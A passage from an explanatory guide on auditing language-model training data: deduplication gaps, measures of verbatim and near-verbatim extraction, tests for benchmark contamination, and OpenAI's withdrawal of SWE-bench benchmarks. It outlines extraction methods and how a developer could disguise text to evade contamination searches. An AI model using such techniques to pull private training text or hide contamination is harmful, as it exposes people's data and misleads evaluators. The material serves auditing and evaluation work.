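If the developer searches for duplicates one shard at a time, planting test copies in a small extract can give misleadingly good results, because the whole extract may fit in one shard. The auditor should scatter the copies through the full corpus and ask for copy counts across all shards.

Even a thorough search for exact text can miss near-duplicates. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted every exact occurrence of the sequences a model had memorised and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them word for word. When the researchers instead deleted all training text that shared a short n-gram with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates and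 to text that a model can continue without having trained on it, such as "Part I, Part II, Part III".

A developer could also hide text from the search on purpose. The same researchers fine-tuned models on versions of an unseen news passage with randomly flipped capitals or replaced tokens. These versions shared no n-grams with the original passage, but the models still learned to complete it. Lowercasing text before the search exposes the flipped capitals but not the replaced tokens.

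### Four measures of copying

| Measure | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted output | Generates text without a prompt and counts the tokens in 50-token runs that occur in the corpus | Passages that the model produces only when given their opening, and slightly altered copies |
| Greedy continuation | Gives the model 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 | Passages with even one token that is not the model's first choice |
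| Probabilistic extraction | Computes the probability that the model generates exactly the next 50 tokens | Slightly altered copies, and passages that need a different prompt |
| Near-verbatim estimate | Adds up the probabilities of continuations within five token edits of the original | Copies with more changes, and continuations that the search drops |

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* gives an example of memorization that greedy decoding misses. The largest Pythia model correctly predicted the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. It ranked the correct 37th token second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the passage counted as not memorized. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%, about once in six attempts.

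If a passage has probability q of appearing in one attempt, the number of attempts n needed to obtain it at least once with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a model has probability q of reproducing a passage verbatim on each attempt, then 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one copy when q is 16.2%. When q is 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 attempts. Calculating q takes no more compute than the greedy test.

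Near copies are harder to count because a passage has a great many slightly altered versions. Estimating their total probability by random sampling can take 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, instead keep the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and extend each with its 40 most likely next tokens. They then add up the probabilities of the continuations within five edits of the original. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The sum is a lower bound because the search drops some continuations.

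### How far the greedy test understates the risk

The table gives the share of tested training passages that each measure counted as extractable.

| Model and text | Greedy, exact | Probabilistic, exact | Greedy, near-verbatim | Probabilistic, near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters, Enron emails | 1.3% | 9.04% | – | – |
| Pythia, 12 billion, Enron emails | 3.07% | 16.07% | – | – |
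| OLMo 2, 32 billion, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.42% | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The probabilistic figures for Pythia are the maximum for any number of attempts, while those for OLMo 2 count only passages with a probability of at least 0.1%. The sevenfold gap for the smaller Pythia model overstates the practical risk because it includes passages that would take a huge number of attempts to reproduce. With 500,000 attempts per passage and a required 90% chance of success, the rate was 4.4%, still more than three times the greedy rate. For emails outside the training data, the rate was 0.3%.

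The greedy test can also overstate the risk from a user who tries only a few times. For the smaller Pythia model, the share of passages that a user had an even chance of extracting matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per passage. The two measures can also rank models differently. A Pythia model with a billion parameters had a higher greedy rate than a GPT-Neo model of similar size, but a lower probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

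Near copies matter most for large models. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby* and found 1,606 passages that reached the 0.1% threshold only when they counted near copies. Under their sampling settings, 1,289 of these passages had zero probability of being copied exactly. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

All these figures come from one prompt length and one version of each model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) combined results from several prompt lengths, model sizes and training snapshots of Pythia. Combining any two of these raised the extraction rate two- to threefold. Some passages came out only with a shorter prompt or from a smaller model. Deduplicating The Pile lowered the rates, but combined attacks still recovered more text than any single attack. An auditor should therefore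 try several prompt lengths and test every model size the developer released.

### Comparing with unseen text

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports a test of OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With greedy decoding and ten-token targets, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent copying. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the unseen passages was text the model had trained on.

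The same comparison shows whether an individual passage has an unusually high probability. If c of N unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest possible value is about 0.02%. The unseen passages must resemble the suspect ones in source, format and length, or the comparison will also measure those differences. A passage may be memorised even if the test doesn't detect it, since another prompt might make the model reproduce it.

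### Reporting by copy count

A single extraction rate from a random sample mostly reflects text that occurs once, which models rarely copy. The auditor should group passages by how many copies the data held before and after cleaning, and test equally many passages from each group. Greedy decoding is also least reliable for repeated text. In a test on phone numbers in The Pile, the gap between greedy and probabilistic extraction rates widened as the number of copies rose.

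### Checking the benchmark scores

The easiest check is to score flagged and unflagged test items separately, but training on leaked items can raise both scores. Newly written items avoid this problem if they closely match the originals. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K on human solve rate, number of solution steps and answer size.

Since the new items may still be harder, the auditor should also test a model that cannot have trained on the original items, and subtract its drop in score from the suspect model's. Both sets of items need to be large. With 1,000 items in each, the difference between two scores near 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a three-point inflation could go unnoticed.

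Retraining on the cleaned corpus is the most direct test of the cleaning, but in the earlier retraining checks, the changes were no larger than the variation between training runs. An auditor who can do only one or two runs would learn more from planted test items.

### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders can sometimes use the order of a benchmark's questions to detect whether a model trained on it. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that hasn't trained on the file should give the published order about the same probability as a shuffled one. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test that compares these probabilities. If the published order is significantly more likely, the model has probably trained on the file. The test detected test sets planted in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, even small ones that appeared only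 a few times, and found little evidence of widespread strong contamination in four public models.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports more signs of contamination. At a significance level of 0.001, the test flagged four multilingual datasets, including PAWS-X and XCOPA, for instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. It found no contamination in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that the benchmark data may have leaked into Gemma through its instruction data. A search of web text alone would not cover that data.

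The order test controls false alarms but can miss a leak. Braun notes that it can't detect paraphrased questions, questions in a different format, or questions that entered the corpus one at a time. For example, a quiz site that copies ten questions doesn't preserve the file's order. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, and a positive result doesn't show how much the leak raised the score.

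Braun tried to detect contamination from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. The method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate benchmark questions from comparable questions that the model hasn't trained on. If the probe does better than is possible from the wording alone, the model may have trained on the benchmark. Braun uses only the activations from before the answer, since later ones could reflect the probability the model gives the answer.

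The method detected no contamination in any of Braun's tests, including those on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. One result looked significant at first, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in his correction. A negative result is therefore no evidence that a model is clean. The method also needs the model's parameters and a closely matched set of unseen questions, which most benchmarks lack.

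### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

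The first of OpenAI's two reasons was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that failed all the faulty tasks could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

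The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes.

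These findings show that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model recalled or estimate how much the training raised its scores. Deleting copies of the benchmark from a corpus would not have solved the problem, because the fixes are also in the projects' public code.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. An automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken, according to the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). It named no replacement and called for new benchmarks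 written by experienced developers.

Developers still report scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives a SWE-bench Pro score of 51.78% and reports that one training stage raised a SWE-bench Verified score from 48.4% to 61.8%. That stage used commit histories and pairs of reported faults and fixes, the kind of data SWE-bench tasks come from. Anyone relying on the gain should check whether NVIDIA excluded the 12 projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on.

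### A worked audit of an invented corpus

The corpus and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has cleaned 1.2 billion web documents with MinHash across the whole corpus, suffix arrays in 40 shards, and a search for 13-word runs shared with 12 benchmarks. The developer reports that 1% of the remaining documents contain a repeated passage.

The auditor compares 10,000 sampled documents with the whole corpus and finds repeated 50-token passages in 9% of them. The developer had counted repeats only within shards. Before the cleaning, the auditor had also planted 300 examples of each of five kinds of text.

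| Planted text | Found by the pipeline, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of a page | 300 |
| Copy of a page with a new header | 282 |
| Paragraph pasted into two unrelated pages | 8 |
| Test question, word for word | 291 |
| Test question, paraphrased | 3 |

The eight pasted paragraphs are about what 40 shards should give (300/40 = 7.5). The nine missed test questions were shorter than 13 words.

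The auditor then tests the trained model on 1,000 passages from each group, using the near-verbatim estimate with a threshold of 0.1%.

| Copies left in the corpus | Greedy, exact | Probabilistic, near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| None (unseen pages) | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 to 10 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 5% | 14% |
| More than 100 | 31% | 58% |

If 95% of passages in the corpus occur once and only 0.1% occur more than 100 times, the copying rate under greedy decoding for a random sample would be about 0.2%. That average would not show the 31% rate for the most repeated text.

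Finally, the auditor tests the model on 1,000 original mathematics questions and 1,000 new ones. The model scores 74% on the originals and 66% on the new questions. An older model that cannot have trained on the originals scores 61% and 58%. The drop is five points larger for the first model, but the standard error of that difference is about three points, so the auditor can't confirm that the first model's score on the originals is inflated. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error.

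The auditor accepts the whole-document deduplication, asks the developer to repeat the passage search across all shards, and treats the benchmark search as effective only against word-for-word copies.

### What a cleaning report should state

- The version of the corpus, and which training stages the cleaning covered.
- For each deduplication step, the unit of comparison, the normalisation, the n-gram length and the similarity threshold.
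- Whether each search covered the whole corpus or separate shards, and how many shards.
- How many copies the developer kept, with any sampling weights and the number of epochs.
- The documents and tokens removed from each source.
- The share of planted copies that the pipeline caught, by type, and the errors found by reading pairs near the threshold.
- Every benchmark searched for, with its version, split and matching rule, and the date of the search.
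- The share of each benchmark's items that had a match, and scores with and without those items.
- How the developer searched for paraphrased and translated test items.
- Extraction rates by copy count, with the prompt length, decoding method and matching rule, and the rate for unseen text.
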